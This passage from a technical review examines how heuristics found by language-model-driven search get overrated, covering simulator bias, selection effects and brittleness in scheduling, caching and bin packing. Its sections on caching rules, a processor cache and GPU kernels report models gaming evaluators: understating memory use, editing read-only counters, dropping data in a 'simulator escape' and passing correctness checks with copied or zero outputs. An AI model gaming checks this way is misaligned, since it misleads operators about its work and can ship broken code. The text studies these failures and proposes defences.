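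In *Learning in situ*, the preprint of the same study, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner test. They trained a second version of Fugu in an emulator, with the same design and goal as the original. The emulator ran the real Puffer server and real web browsers, and varied the connection speed to match recordings from American broadband lines. On the live site, this version did far worse than the original Fugu and every other algorithm. Since the design was the same, the likely cause is the training environment.

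The ranking of the other algorithms changed too. In the emulator, nearly all of them traded off fewer stalls against better picture quality, with Pensieve stalling least. On the live site this pattern largely disappeared. A search is especially vulnerable to ranking errors because it uses the ranking to choose its winner. It can still pick the right candidate if the simulator overstates every gain by half, but if the simulator ranks the candidates in the wrong order, the search may keep a bad rule and discard a good one.

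### Correcting the recording

Alomar and colleagues later used Puffer data to show how replay can give wrong results even with real recordings. They took more than ten months of data from July 2020 to June 2021, with over 230,000 sessions on slower connections. They hid the results for one algorithm, BBA, and tried to predict them from sessions that used another, BOLA2.

Their ordinary replay assumed that BBA would have seen the same network speeds as BOLA2, and its predictions of how much video BBA's viewers had buffered were closer to BOLA2's record than to BBA's. The assumption failed because the recorded speed depends partly on the algorithm that was running. Puffer had assigned viewers at random, so the two groups should have had equally good connections, yet their recorded speeds clearly differed. An internet connection takes time to reach full speed, and an algorithm that asks for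 small files may finish each download before it does.

CausalSim corrects for this by estimating the hidden condition, such as the capacity of the connection, and then predicting what speed the new algorithm would have achieved under it. Random assignment makes the estimate possible because every algorithm should have met the same mix of hidden conditions. CausalSim is therefore trained to produce estimates that can't be used to tell which algorithm made the recording.

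CausalSim's predictions of stall rates were off by at most 28 percent, compared with 49 to 68 percent for ordinary replay. A neural network trained on the same data without CausalSim's correction was off by 29 to 187 percent, so replacing a simulator with a learned model doesn't by itself remove the bias.

Alomar and colleagues also used CausalSim to tune BOLA1, an existing algorithm that stalled more than BBA, and tested the tuned version on the live site. Ordinary replay predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, so an engineer relying on replay would have rejected it. On the live site it stalled 0.7 times as much as BBA, with similar picture quality.

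CausalSim also cut the average error by a factor of 5.1 on the problem of assigning jobs to servers of different speeds, but this was in an artificial environment. A real cluster scheduler would be harder to simulate because each placement in a cell changes the conditions for later jobs, whereas one viewer's choice of video quality has little effect on most other viewers. The method also needs data from a randomized experiment on the live system, which operators may have to repeat when the system changes. CausalSim makes this data more useful for a team that already runs such experiments, but it cannot replace the experiments.

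### Google's virtual machine schedulers

Google used replay in a more favorable setting in its work on virtual machines. NILAS groups virtual machines that will probably finish around the same time, so that whole physical machines become empty. Operators use the empty machines for large customers and for updates, or switch them to low power. A second method, LAVA, fills the gaps beside long-running virtual machines with ones that should finish at least ten times sooner.

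Ling and colleagues recorded when virtual machines started, stopped and restarted, and replayed these events through the production scheduler code. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of empty physical machines. A pool is a group of machines reserved for one type of virtual machine. C2 is a type designed for performance, and E2 is a cheaper one.

| Method | Test | Increase in empty machines |
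|---|---|---|
| NILAS | Simulation of 24 C2 pools over seven weeks of 2024 | 6.1 on average |
| LAVA | Same simulation | 6.5 on average |
| NILAS | Live, on half of the machines in each of three C2 pools | 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 |
| NILAS | Live, on one whole C2 pool | 4.9 (95% interval 0.54 to 9.2) |
| NILAS | Live, on one whole E2 pool | 6.1 (95% interval 1.9 to 10.0) |
| NILAS | Live, fleet-wide for one type of virtual machine | 4 |

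The live gain in the four C2 pilots averaged about 4.8 points, somewhat below the simulated 6.1. The pools and periods differ, so this gap does not prove that the simulator was too optimistic. Ling and colleagues report that simulated fragmentation closely matched their production experiments, but this agreement covers only NILAS. In October 2025, Worah and Maas still described LAVA's extra 0.4 points as a simulation result.

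Replay probably works better for virtual machines than for video because its main assumption is closer to the truth. Customers often decide when to shut down a virtual machine, and C2 gives each machine a fixed share of the hardware, so other machines on the same hardware have less influence on how long it runs. The assumption is weaker for batch jobs that stop when their work is done and compete for shared processors.

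The starting state also affected the simulated benefit of NILAS. Google had not consistently saved the scheduler's full state, so Ling and colleagues rebuilt it by placing all the virtual machines that were running when the recording began, then simulating two more days before measuring. Many of those virtual machines stayed where the old method had put them, which reduced the benefit. The same would happen in a real rollout because operators' clusters are already in use, so a simulation that starts with an empty cluster overstates the benefit.

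Perfect information can inflate a result in the same way. With the true lifetime of every virtual machine, NILAS gained 9.5 points in simulation instead of 6.1. A third method, LARS, decides the order in which to move virtual machines off a physical machine that needs maintenance. In simulation it avoided about 4.5 percent of moves, but it also used true lifetimes, so a live version that relies on predictions would probably avoid fewer.

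### Checking the simulator against known results

Before using a simulator to judge a new heuristic, engineers should replay a recent period with the current heuristic and compare the outcome with the live records. The simulated cell should start from the same state as the real one. If the results differ, the engineers need to find out why. Ling and colleagues, for example, traced most of the gap in their comparison to machines that Google had added or removed during the period.

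A comparison between the simulator and the live system should use quantities that the heuristic can affect. Ling and colleagues found that simulated processor utilization across a cluster was within 1.59 percent of the real figure on average. This confirms that the simulator had the right workload, but it is weak evidence about placement, because if the same virtual machines run on the same set of physical machines, total utilization will be similar wherever the scheduler puts them. Fragmentation, stranded resources and job waiting time are more informative.

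A simulator can pass this check and still be wrong about a new heuristic. The current heuristic produced the recording, so the recorded job durations already include its effects, and the main assumption of replay holds automatically. The replay that failed to predict BBA from BOLA2's sessions would have reproduced BOLA2's own results quite well.

The next check is to replay a past change whose real effect is known. Engineers take a recording from before the change, run the old and new heuristics on it, and compare the predicted difference with the one they measured after deployment. The past change should resemble the new one, so a change to packing is a better test of a packing simulator than a change to job priorities. Including a change that failed also helps, because a simulator that predicts gains for everything would pass a test of successes only. Teams with records from several heuristics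 running at the same time can hold out one heuristic's records and predict them from the others, as Alomar and colleagues did.

The live measurement has its own uncertainty. In the C2 pool where NILAS ran on every machine, the 95 percent interval for the gain was 0.54 to 9.2 points, so predicted gains of 1 point and 9 points would both have been consistent with it. Comparing the simulator with several past changes, or with one that was measured precisely, is a much stricter test.

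If the simulator fails, better recordings may help. Engineers could record the amount of work in each job instead of its duration, then calculate the duration from the conditions on the machine where the new heuristic places it. If they can't, they could repeat the replay with jobs slowed on crowded machines, for example by 3 percent and then by 19 percent, the two differences that Verma and colleagues measured. If the new heuristic performs better in every replay, the fixed durations probably do not explain its advantage.

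Cheng and colleagues suggest refining a simulator until its metrics match those of the real system. The team should reserve at least one past change for the final check, because matching a result the simulator was tuned to reproduce doesn't show that it can predict others. Even if the simulator passes, a search may find a loophole that no past change exposed, because it tries thousands of unusual candidates, while past changes are mostly ones that engineers thought sensible.

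## Checking whether the search has fitted the test

Even with an accurate simulator, the winning heuristic's score can overstate how good it is, either because the heuristic happened to suit the test workloads or because it exploited the evaluator.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) developed an interface for AlphaEvolve with in-house experts, then studied 11 mathematicians who used it over three months. They report that some candidate programs got falsely high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. In other cases, the score crept upward by chance without real progress.

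These problems need different checks. A candidate that won by luck loses its advantage on new test data, but one that exploits a flaw in the evaluator usually keeps it, because the flaw is still there.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average.

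In the earlier example, where 1,000 candidates were no better than the old heuristic, the winner's false lead was about 3.2 standard errors (standard deviations of the random error). If the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, the lead is about 0.32 points. The table shows how the lead changes with the number of candidates, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Equally good candidates compared | Winner's expected lead, in standard errors | Lead if the standard error is 0.1 points |
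|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.39 |

The false lead depends more on the standard error than on the number of candidates. Testing 100 candidates instead of 1,000 lowers the false lead from 0.32 to 0.25 points, while halving the standard error and still testing 1,000 lowers it to 0.16. Halving the standard error takes about four times as much independent test data.

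In a real search the candidates differ, so the winner is usually good as well as lucky. Suppose their true gains over the old heuristic follow a normal distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best estimate of a candidate's true gain is then:

estimated gain = observed gain × 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = observed gain × 0.8

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. In an invented example where the winner scores 0.7, engineers should expect a true gain of about 0.56, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.38 to 0.74. Google measured its 0.7 percent figure for Borg on the live fleet, so this correction does not apply to it.

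The formula does not include the number of candidates, so under these assumptions it adjusts a score of 0.7 to 0.56 whether the score belongs to the best of 1,000 candidates or to the only one tested. A larger search only makes such a score more likely.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent and normal, that the true gains are also normal, and that the average candidate is as good as the old heuristic. The last assumption is often too optimistic, since most edits to a well-tuned heuristic make it worse. If the average candidate is 0.5 points worse than the old heuristic, the same score of 0.7 implies an expected true gain of only 0.46. The errors are probably not independent either, because candidates in an evolutionary search descend from one another and run on the same workloads, so 1,000 of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones. If a search occasionally finds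 a new idea that is far better than everything else, the formula will shrink that idea's score too much.

To estimate the two standard deviations, engineers can score the same candidates on several separate samples of workloads. The variation in one candidate's score from sample to sample gives the standard error. The variation between candidates, after subtracting the part due to error, gives the spread of true gains. The samples have to contain different workloads, because rerunning a deterministic evaluator on the same ones repeats the same error.

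The correction matters most late in a search. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, most score graphs rise quickly at first and then flatten. If the true quality of the late candidates varies by only 0.05 points and the standard error is still 0.1, the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A late candidate that scores 0.1 points above its rivals is then probably only about 0.02 points better.

### How a held-out set wears out

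A held-out set gives an unbiased result for one candidate because the set was not used to choose that candidate. The results become biased once engineers use them to choose between candidates. In the example above, if engineers test 20 equally good finalists on the held-out set and keep the one that scores best, its expected lead is 0.19 points, which is due entirely to chance.

The same thing can happen slowly. A team might run 20 searches over several months, each with a slightly different prompt, and check every winner on the same held-out set. If the team deploys the winner with the best result, it has used the held-out set to choose among 20 heuristics. Engineers can also pass information from the held-out set to the search. If the held-out results show that a heuristic handles large jobs badly, and someone adds a hint about large jobs to the prompt, the next search will partly fit the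 held-out set, even though the program never read it.

Published results sometimes mix search data with test data. In one of their spot-machine experiments, Cheng and colleagues used 30 percent of the recordings to give feedback to the search and reported the final result on the full set. *Vulcan* used 5 percent of 21,600 test cases for the search and reported results on all of them. If a heuristic saved 10 percent on the cases used in the search and 5 percent on the rest, the reported saving would be 6.5 percent with an overlap of 30 percent, and 5.25 percent with an overlap of 5 percent.

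The small overlap in *Vulcan* may still understate the problem. Its 21,600 cases combine availability records for four types of cloud machine with many different job settings, so each record probably appears in many cases. A 5 percent sample could include most of the availability patterns in the full set. Holding out whole records, such as all those from a later month, would give a cleaner test.

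### Caching rules that misreported their memory

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify failures in 420 records from their searches. In about a third, the program failed to run or exceeded its budget, and in roughly half, the search stalled. In the remaining sixth or so, the final program ran but was flawed, for instance because it fitted the test workloads too closely or exploited the evaluator. These flawed programs are the most dangerous for an operator because, unlike programs that crash, they still get a score, and one that exploits the evaluator can rank first.

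The current version of *Vulcan*, which will appear at the EuroSys conference in 2027, examines such failures in detail. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to write rules for choosing which object to remove from a full cache. A cache is a small, fast store that keeps copies of frequently used data. The model could write the entire rule, including its memory management code. The researchers tested the rules on ten recordings of storage traffic in a simulator called libCacheSim, and compared them with simply removing the object that arrived first.

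In one experiment, a 50-round evolutionary search produced several rules with understated memory figures, including the highest-scoring rule. Each rule in libCacheSim must include a figure for how many bytes of its own records it keeps per cached object. In these rules the figure was 16 bytes, but they used up to 40. The simulator used this figure to decide whether another object would fit, so it let in more objects than the cache could hold. This inflated the hit rate, the share of requests that the cache can answer.

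The effect of this gap depends on object size. A 100-byte object takes up to 140 bytes but counts as 116, so the cache can hold about 21 percent too many objects. For 4,096-byte objects, the excess is only about 0.6 percent. An evaluator's scores can therefore be nearly correct on one recording and badly wrong on another.

The researchers corrected the memory figures by hand. The best rule then improved on the simple method by 1.2 to 13.66 percent, which is comparable to several rules written by people. So the search had found something useful, but its score exaggerated how useful. (The uncorrected gains of 3 to 5.1 percent mentioned earlier come from the paper's appendix, which gives different figures for this experiment.)

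In another experiment, the researchers gave the task ten times to Claude Code, an agent that can read and edit the simulator's code. Four of the ten rules changed internal counters that a rule is only allowed to read. One rule contained a double-free bug, which releases the same piece of memory twice and can crash a program or corrupt its data. The tests never triggered it. According to the appendix's account of such a bug, libCacheSim has two ways of removing an object, and the evaluator used only one.

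The double-free bug did not affect the score, so neither the shrinkage formula nor a new set of recordings would have revealed it. In production, the first program to use the other removal function could crash the cache.

These failures can occur even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. When the model added fields to its records, it may simply not have updated the stated size. The search would still favor the mistake because it raised the score.

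### A processor cache that lost data

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design rules for a processor's last-level cache, the last cache it checks before going to slower main memory. They tested the rules in ChampSim, a widely used simulator that replays recorded instructions and counts how many the processor completes per cycle.

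In an early experiment, a rule called Policy12 appeared to beat Mockingjay, the best existing rule, by 3 percent in one configuration and 4 percent in another. It achieved this by losing data:

1. When the processor wrote data, Policy12 told the cache not to store it. In some real designs the data would then go straight to main memory.
2. ChampSim does not support this, so the data disappeared from the simulated system.
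3. The cache could keep a more useful piece of data in its place, and main memory had fewer writes to handle, so the simulated processor ran faster.
4. ChampSim contains a check that forbids such bypassing, but the compiler removes it from the fast version of the simulator, which the search needed.
5. ChampSim replays a recording and does not compute the program's results, so no wrong answer appeared that could reveal the loss.

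Gupta and colleagues call this a "simulator escape". Testing on more programs would probably not have exposed it, since nearly every program writes data, but the size of the gain was a clue. New rules in this field typically improve on their predecessors by 1 to 3 percent, and Policy31, the team's eventual single-core design, beat Mockingjay by 0.7 and 0.9 percent. Policy12's false gain was more than four times as large. However, a loophole worth 0.5 percent would have looked like a normal improvement.

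The team also found that some gains on short simulations did not persist on longer ones. The standard test simulates 1 billion instructions of each program, which could take over 12 hours. With 19 programs in two configurations, fully testing one candidate might use more than 400 processor-hours. The search for Policy31 therefore simulated at most 100 million instructions per program, within an hour, and the team checked the results on the full billion.

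A short run can mislead because a rule that suits a program's opening phase may do badly later, when the program behaves differently and works on other data. The longer run tests this, but it uses the same 19 programs, so it does not show how the rule performs on other programs. For programs from Google's data centers, the final runs were 75 million instructions, compared with 20 or 50 million during the search, which is a much weaker check than the tenfold increase for Policy31.

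A tuned version of Policy31 had no separate test. AlphaEvolve adjusted the policy's settings for each program on the full billion instructions, and the team reported the gain on the same runs. The 2.4 percent gain over the best earlier rule is therefore a search score. It would be a fair estimate for a chip that runs exactly those programs on the same data, but real programs process different data from day to day.

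### GPU kernels that skip the work

Researchers have found many ways to pass tests of graphics processor (GPU) programs, called kernels, without writing a faster kernel. This happens even though kernels seem easy to evaluate, since the evaluator can compare a kernel's output with a correct answer and then time it. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran NVIDIA's optimization agent on 235 kernel problems and flagged 14.5 percent of its submissions for exploiting the evaluator. If a search had picked the fastest submissions without checking for exploits, they could have made up an even larger share of the winners.

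*Kevin* (2025) describes simple exploits by a language model trained to write kernels. Sometimes the model copied the reference program, which guaranteed a correct answer at the original speed. At other times it wrote a faulty kernel with a fallback that ran the reference program whenever the kernel failed. The researchers then gave no reward to any program that contained certain words, such as "try" and "except", which create a fallback in Python. This stops the known tricks, but it also rejects legitimate code that uses those words, and a new trick may not need them.

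A gap in the correctness test is harder to notice. KernelBench, a popular set of kernel problems, accepts an output if every number in it satisfies:

|correct − candidate| ≤ t + t × |candidate|

The tolerance t allows for rounding errors and is 0.0001 for calculations with 32-bit numbers. If a kernel outputs only zeros, the left-hand side is the size of the correct value and the right-hand side is t, so the zeros pass whenever every correct value is smaller than 0.0001. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a problem whose largest correct value is about 0.000004, so a kernel that does no work passes. With certain 16-bit numbers, the tolerance rises to 0.01 and zeros pass on more of the problems. These exploits appeared in ordinary model output, before any search or training had rewarded them.

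A slow baseline can also exaggerate a gain. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrects this by comparing each kernel with a reference that uses the GPU's faster arithmetic mode. It adds a hidden correctness test with four different distributions of input data. A kernel that works only on the inputs used during development should fail this test, even if its speed was measured accurately.

### Remedies and their costs

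No single check covers both luck and exploitation.

| Remedy | Effect on a lucky winner | Effect on evaluator exploitation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh final test set | Removes the advantage | Usually none | New recordings for each final test |
| Longer or more realistic runs | Expose gains that do not last | Expose gaps found only in the fast test | Hours or days per finalist |
| Independent accounting | None | Exposes false claims about whatever it measures | Engineering time and slower tests |
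| Restricted language | Little | Prevents some kinds of faulty code | A new interface, and fewer possible designs |
| Human review | Little | Can expose a gap nobody expected | Expert time |

Operators can get fresh test data more easily than academic researchers, because a running system produces more every day. A team can choose its candidate first and then record the workloads for the final test. It should also decide before the test what result would justify deployment. If the candidate fails and the team revises it, the next version needs new data. A recording with many jobs may still contain little independent evidence, because jobs from the same cell in the same week share many conditions. A recording of ten cells over four weeks is usually more informative than a recording of one cell with ten times as many jobs.

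Staged evaluation reserves long runs for a few finalists. It is better to carry forward ten candidates than one, because the leader on the short test may not be the best on the long one. Picking the best of ten also creates some selection bias, so the fresh test set should come last. The final stage can also use more realistic equipment. In one *Vulcan* experiment, the search developed a memory-management rule for a particular program on emulated hardware. On the real hardware, the program ran about 4 percent slower with that rule than with an existing method.

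Independent accounting means the evaluator measures resources itself instead of accepting the candidate's figures. A cache simulator could count the memory that a rule allocates, which would have exposed the 40 bytes. The evaluator can also check that nothing goes missing. Cheng and colleagues note that it is easy to confirm that a load balancer has scheduled every task or that a router has forwarded every packet. For a job scheduler, the number of jobs submitted should equal the number waiting, running, finished or stopped. Without this check, a heuristic might reduce stranded resources in the simulator by making it drop jobs that are hard to place.

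These checks slow down each test, but the slowest ones need to run only on the final candidates. For example, the search needed the fast version of the ChampSim simulator, which lacked a check. One short run of Policy12 in the slower version should have triggered that check.

An evaluation should also measure drawbacks that the score leaves out, such as longer running time. The caching rules in *Vulcan*'s main experiments took on average 13.4 times as long to run in the simulator as the simple first-in, first-out method. The search scored them on how many requests the cache missed, and its only control on speed was a time limit. An operator whose processors are already busy might prefer a faster rule that misses a few more requests.

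Physical limits provide another check. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which a given GPU could do each task, based on the number of calculations and the amount of data to move. If a kernel appears faster than this, either the limit is wrong or the kernel has skipped some of the work.

Writing heuristics in a restricted language prevents certain faults, so they don't have to be found afterward. *Vulcan* introduces such a language, called Anvil, which allows arithmetic, conditions and loops with a fixed limit, but leaves out arrays, direct access to memory and functions that call themselves. A valid Anvil program therefore cannot corrupt memory, keep using more of it, or run forever. Many good heuristics need a record of past events, so Anvil programs can call a library of trusted code for things like moving averages. The guarantee holds only if that library is also safe.

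In this design, the model writes only the code that makes the decision, for example by scoring each cached object. Developers write the surrounding code that keeps the records and removes objects, so the model's code cannot misreport memory use. The researchers wrote 62 to 104 lines of this surrounding code for each of the four tasks they tried, on top of a shared library and a compiler of about 3,500 lines each.

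The restriction also rules out some designs, but the loss was small in these experiments. With the same search budget, restricted search saved 1.7 times as much as unrestricted search on one spot-machine task and about 7 percent less on another. Tighter limits hurt performance more. When the model could choose only among eight objects that a standard caching rule had already selected, the best result was almost the same as with the rule alone.

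Anvil's guarantees cover how the code runs, not whether its decisions are good. An Anvil program can still score well on the test data by chance or exploit a simulator that counts something wrongly. It will eventually finish, but it may be too slow for production.

Human review can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Gupta and colleagues told the model it would be disqualified if its cache rule used more than 48 kilobytes of storage, but the model sometimes ignored such instructions. An automatic check could reject programs with too many lines but could not work out how much storage a design would need on a real chip, so people had to assess this for the final candidates.

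They also switched on Policy31's four new features one at a time to see which produced its gain. Two accounted for most of it. Testing features separately helps reviewers check for exploitation, because they can ask whether each one has a plausible reason to help. It is also slow, and the team expects such verification to remain a bottleneck. Shorter programs, such as Google's seven-line formula, take much less work to verify.

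Some teams use language models for part of the review. Before a search starts, the interface built by Bäuerle and colleagues lets users try out the evaluator, and a critique agent looks for known ways to exploit it. This takes little time compared with a search that may run for days. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) first analyzes the code to check that the program uses the generated kernel, then uses GPT-5 to look for known exploits and anything else suspicious. Since GPT-5 was also trained to write the kernels, it may overlook the same mistakes when reviewing them as when writing them.

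*KernelBench-Verified* uses models from two companies to judge each winning kernel independently. The models can answer "uncertain" if the code alone does not show whether the kernel is correct, and an operator would still need a person to examine those cases.

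## Testing workloads the search did not see

A held-out set can show that a heuristic performs well on data that the search did not use to select it. Google's held-out set was a good check for overfitting, but it covered only the jobs and machines that Google had at the time. It could not include programs written the following year or types of machine that Google had not yet bought.

A heuristic's gain may shrink slowly as the workload drifts, which gives the operator time to react. But a brittle heuristic loses a lot of performance after a small or rare change in conditions.

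### How much a workload can change in a year

In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a recording of 6.12 billion requests to a platform that runs language models, from April 2025 to April 2026. Over that year, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens (fragments of words) to below 100, while the median input stayed in the thousands. The number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to a peak of more than 400, and the most popular models changed.

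Output length largely determines how long a request takes. If engineers had tuned a scheduling rule on the first month of this recording and tested it on the second, most of the test requests would have been longer than those the rule would face a year later. Many teams have much less data. Of two earlier public recordings of language-model traffic, one covers an hour and the other covers two.

Google's jobs may change more slowly, or in ways that matter less for packing. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a 0.7 percent gain after more than a year in production, which is evidence that the scheduling formula kept working through ordinary changes in the workload. But that figure is a single average, so the gain could have started higher and declined.

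A heuristic's inputs can also change when the programs do not. Google's formula uses the CPU and memory that a job requests, which may differ greatly from what the job actually uses. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) cites research in which users requested too much in over 90 percent of cases. If an operator introduces a tool that trims memory requests more than CPU requests, the formula will rank machines differently for the same programs.

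### Two difficult cases for the scheduling formula

Google's formula scores each machine as −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c and m are the shares of the machine's free CPU and memory that a job would take. Suppose two empty machines each have 8 CPU cores and 32 GB of memory. Two jobs arrive that need 1 core and 4 GB each, followed by one that needs 8 cores and 32 GB.

| Job | Free on machine A | Free on machine B | Score of A | Score of B | Placement |
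|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First small job | 8 cores, 32 GB | 8 cores, 32 GB | −2.25 | −2.25 | A (tie) |
| Second small job | 7 cores, 28 GB | 8 cores, 32 GB | −2.286 | −2.25 | B |
| Large job | 7 cores, 28 GB | 7 cores, 28 GB | – | – | Fits on neither |

Best fit would have put both small jobs on machine A and left B free for the large one. The difference grows with the number of machines. With 100 empty machines and 100 small jobs, the formula puts one job on each machine, so no large job can start even though 87.5 percent of the capacity is free. Best fit would use 13 machines and leave 87 empty.

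An offline test could easily miss this problem. If no job in the recordings needs a whole machine, spreading out the small jobs does no harm in the test, and the problem appears only when someone submits a large job. A measure of stranded resources may not reveal it either, because every machine still has CPU and memory free in the right proportions for more small jobs.

The other difficult case is a job that requests almost no CPU, such as one that needs 0.001 cores and 4 GB. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free, m/c is 1,000 and the score is about −1,000.1. With only 7.9 cores free, the score would be about −987.6. A difference of 0.1 cores therefore changes the score by 12.5 points. The ratio terms almost entirely determine the score, because c and m together can never contribute more than 2.

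This might still rank machines sensibly, since it sends a job that needs only memory to machines with plenty of memory and little CPU. But if the scheduler adds this score to the scores from other criteria, such large numbers could outweigh all the others.

If the job requests no CPU, c is zero and m/c is undefined. In Python, the language of the published code, dividing an ordinary number by zero stops the program with an error. In many other languages the result is infinity, so every machine gets the same score and the formula can't rank them. Testing on recorded jobs would reveal this only if at least one of them requested no CPU.

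Both results concern only the printed formula, not Google's full scheduler. Borg's other rules may prevent both problems, for instance by rejecting or adjusting requests for zero CPU before they reach the formula. A reviewer should test these cases, but they are not evidence that Google's scheduler fails.

### Evolved packing rules on unfamiliar data

The best public evidence on brittleness in evolved heuristics comes from online bin packing. Items arrive one at a time, and a rule must immediately put each one in a bin, with the goal of using as few bins as possible. This is simpler than job scheduling because each item has only one size and never leaves.

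In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five rules written by language models with five standard ones. Three of the model-written rules came from FunSearch and two from a similar method, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH). They ran all ten rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets and measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum.

Best fit came first overall and won on all but two datasets. FSW, a FunSearch rule, had evolved on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads. On 5,000-item problems from the same distribution, FSW used only 0.69 percent more bins than the minimum, compared with 4.14 percent for best fit. Across the 12 datasets, it used 113.21 percent more than the minimum, while best fit used 5.85 percent more. FSW came last on every dataset, including one that used a Weibull distribution with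 different parameters. Testing on held-out problems from the original distribution would not have revealed this failure.

Another FunSearch rule, FS1, did much better and came second overall, though most of the evolved rules failed to generalize. The 12 datasets are also academic test problems, many designed for a version of the task in which all items are known in advance, so the averages are not a reliable forecast for a real cluster.

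Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why these rules succeed on their own data. FS1, which they call c12, had evolved on items between 20 and 100 units in size and bins that hold 150. It works roughly as follows:

1. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, put it in the first bin where it would leave more than 21 units.
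3. Never leave a gap between those two sizes.

Since no item is smaller than 20, a gap of 15 units would never be filled. The rule avoids such gaps by keeping more bins partly open, which helps only if enough items arrive later to fill those bins. FS1 used about 2 percent fewer bins than best fit with 500 items, but it used more than best fit when there were fewer than about 90.

The gain therefore depends on the workload's smallest item and its number of items. This may also explain why FS1 did fairly well elsewhere. In several of Sim and colleagues' datasets, a bin holds thousands of units, so gaps of 7 and 21 units hardly matter. FS1 then behaves much like first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with enough room.

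Even readable code did not always reveal these conditions. FSW (which Herrmann and Pallez call c14) is only a few lines long, but it subtracts the score of each bin's neighbor from the bin's own score. The researchers had to compare its choices with those of a standard rule, item by item, to discover that FSW usually avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20 units. That number appears nowhere in the code, so a reviewer who only read FSW would not have known when to stop using it.

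Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for the smallest gap worth leaving. With thresholds of 5 and 24, it used 2.71 percent fewer bins than best fit on FS1's own distribution. They could adapt it to other distributions in minutes on a laptop, as long as there were many items and the items had a minimum size. With fixed thresholds, the rule is as specialized as the evolved ones.

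The simple rule also has a known worst case. If every item is smaller than the second threshold b, a bin of capacity C may never fill beyond C − b, so the rule can use up to C/(C − b) times as many bins as necessary. With a capacity of 150 and a threshold of 24, that is up to about 19 percent more bins than necessary. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more mathematical theory in language-model serving, warns that heuristics validated on current workloads "may fail silently on future workloads". A worst-case bound holds even for workloads nobody has recorded, although it may be much worse than anything that happens in practice.

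### Searching for hard workloads

Engineers can also try to prevent brittleness during the search. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, alternate between improving the heuristic and making its test harder:

1. A language model evolves packing rules on five training problems.
2. Every five generations, a small separate search, which needs no language model, mixes nine basic shapes of size distribution and looks for a mix on which the current best rule does badly.
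3. If the new workload is too far from the training data, the program moves it back to a set distance from the nearest training problem.
4. The program adds the hard workload to the test set and scores all the rules again.

The researchers trained on a Weibull distribution and tested on five others. The table gives the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds the minimum, for problems with 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. Like EoH, ReEvo is a search method that trains on a fixed set of problems.

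| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.78 |
| ReEvo | 5.47 | 6.54 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.79 |
| RAISE | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |

Liu and colleagues say that existing methods degrade by up to 19 times under distribution shift. This figure compares EoH's 5.303 percent waste on exponential sizes with the 0.273 percent of another version of RAISE on the same problems, not with EoH's own waste before the shift. It is a ratio of waste, and the total number of bins differs by only about 5 percent. But for a fleet operator, a 5 percent increase in machines would be about seven times the size of the gain Google reported.

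Distribution shift did not always hurt performance. On lognormal sizes, both ordinary searches beat best fit, and ReEvo had the lowest waste in the table. RAISE mostly removed the large losses. It beat best fit on two of the five distributions and was slightly behind on the other three. Its average may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers tried four distance limits on these test distributions and the table shows the best of them.

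In a separate comparison across all problem sizes, RAISE averaged 1.95 percent waste, against 3.60 percent without its search for hard workloads. Keeping that search but skipping step 3 was worse, at 5.96 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that without this step the search optimizes for extreme workloads at the expense of typical ones. But removing a related check on distance raised waste only to 2.01 percent, so the evidence on how strictly to limit the search is mixed.

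The benefit was also much smaller on other problems. For factory jobs on 10 machines, RAISE's schedules were only about 0.1 percent shorter than EoH's, and all the evolved rules easily beat the standard ones despite the shift. Brittleness in bin packing therefore doesn't imply that every evolved heuristic is brittle. Liu and colleagues also varied only one quantity at a time, such as item size, but a cluster scheduler has to handle CPU and memory together, and the relation between them can change too.

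### The case for specialization

Many engineers would not count poor performance on unfamiliar data as a fault. A heuristic that exploits the features of an operator's particular workloads and machines can do better on them than one that has to work everywhere.

*Vulcan* tested 17 existing caching rules on 106 recordings of storage traffic, each from a different customer. No rule was the best on even half of the recordings, and the leading rules changed with the size of the cache. For example, ARC did well in very small caches and LIRS did well in large ones. A single general rule therefore gives up some performance for most customers. The loss may be small, because a count of wins does not show how close the second-best rule came.

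Rules written by people can also do poorly on workloads they weren't designed for. When Nixon and colleagues simulated caches for language-model requests, ARC did substantially worse at intermediate cache sizes than a rule that removes the least recently used entry. Several other sophisticated rules, designed for web and storage traffic, also failed to beat the simplest methods.

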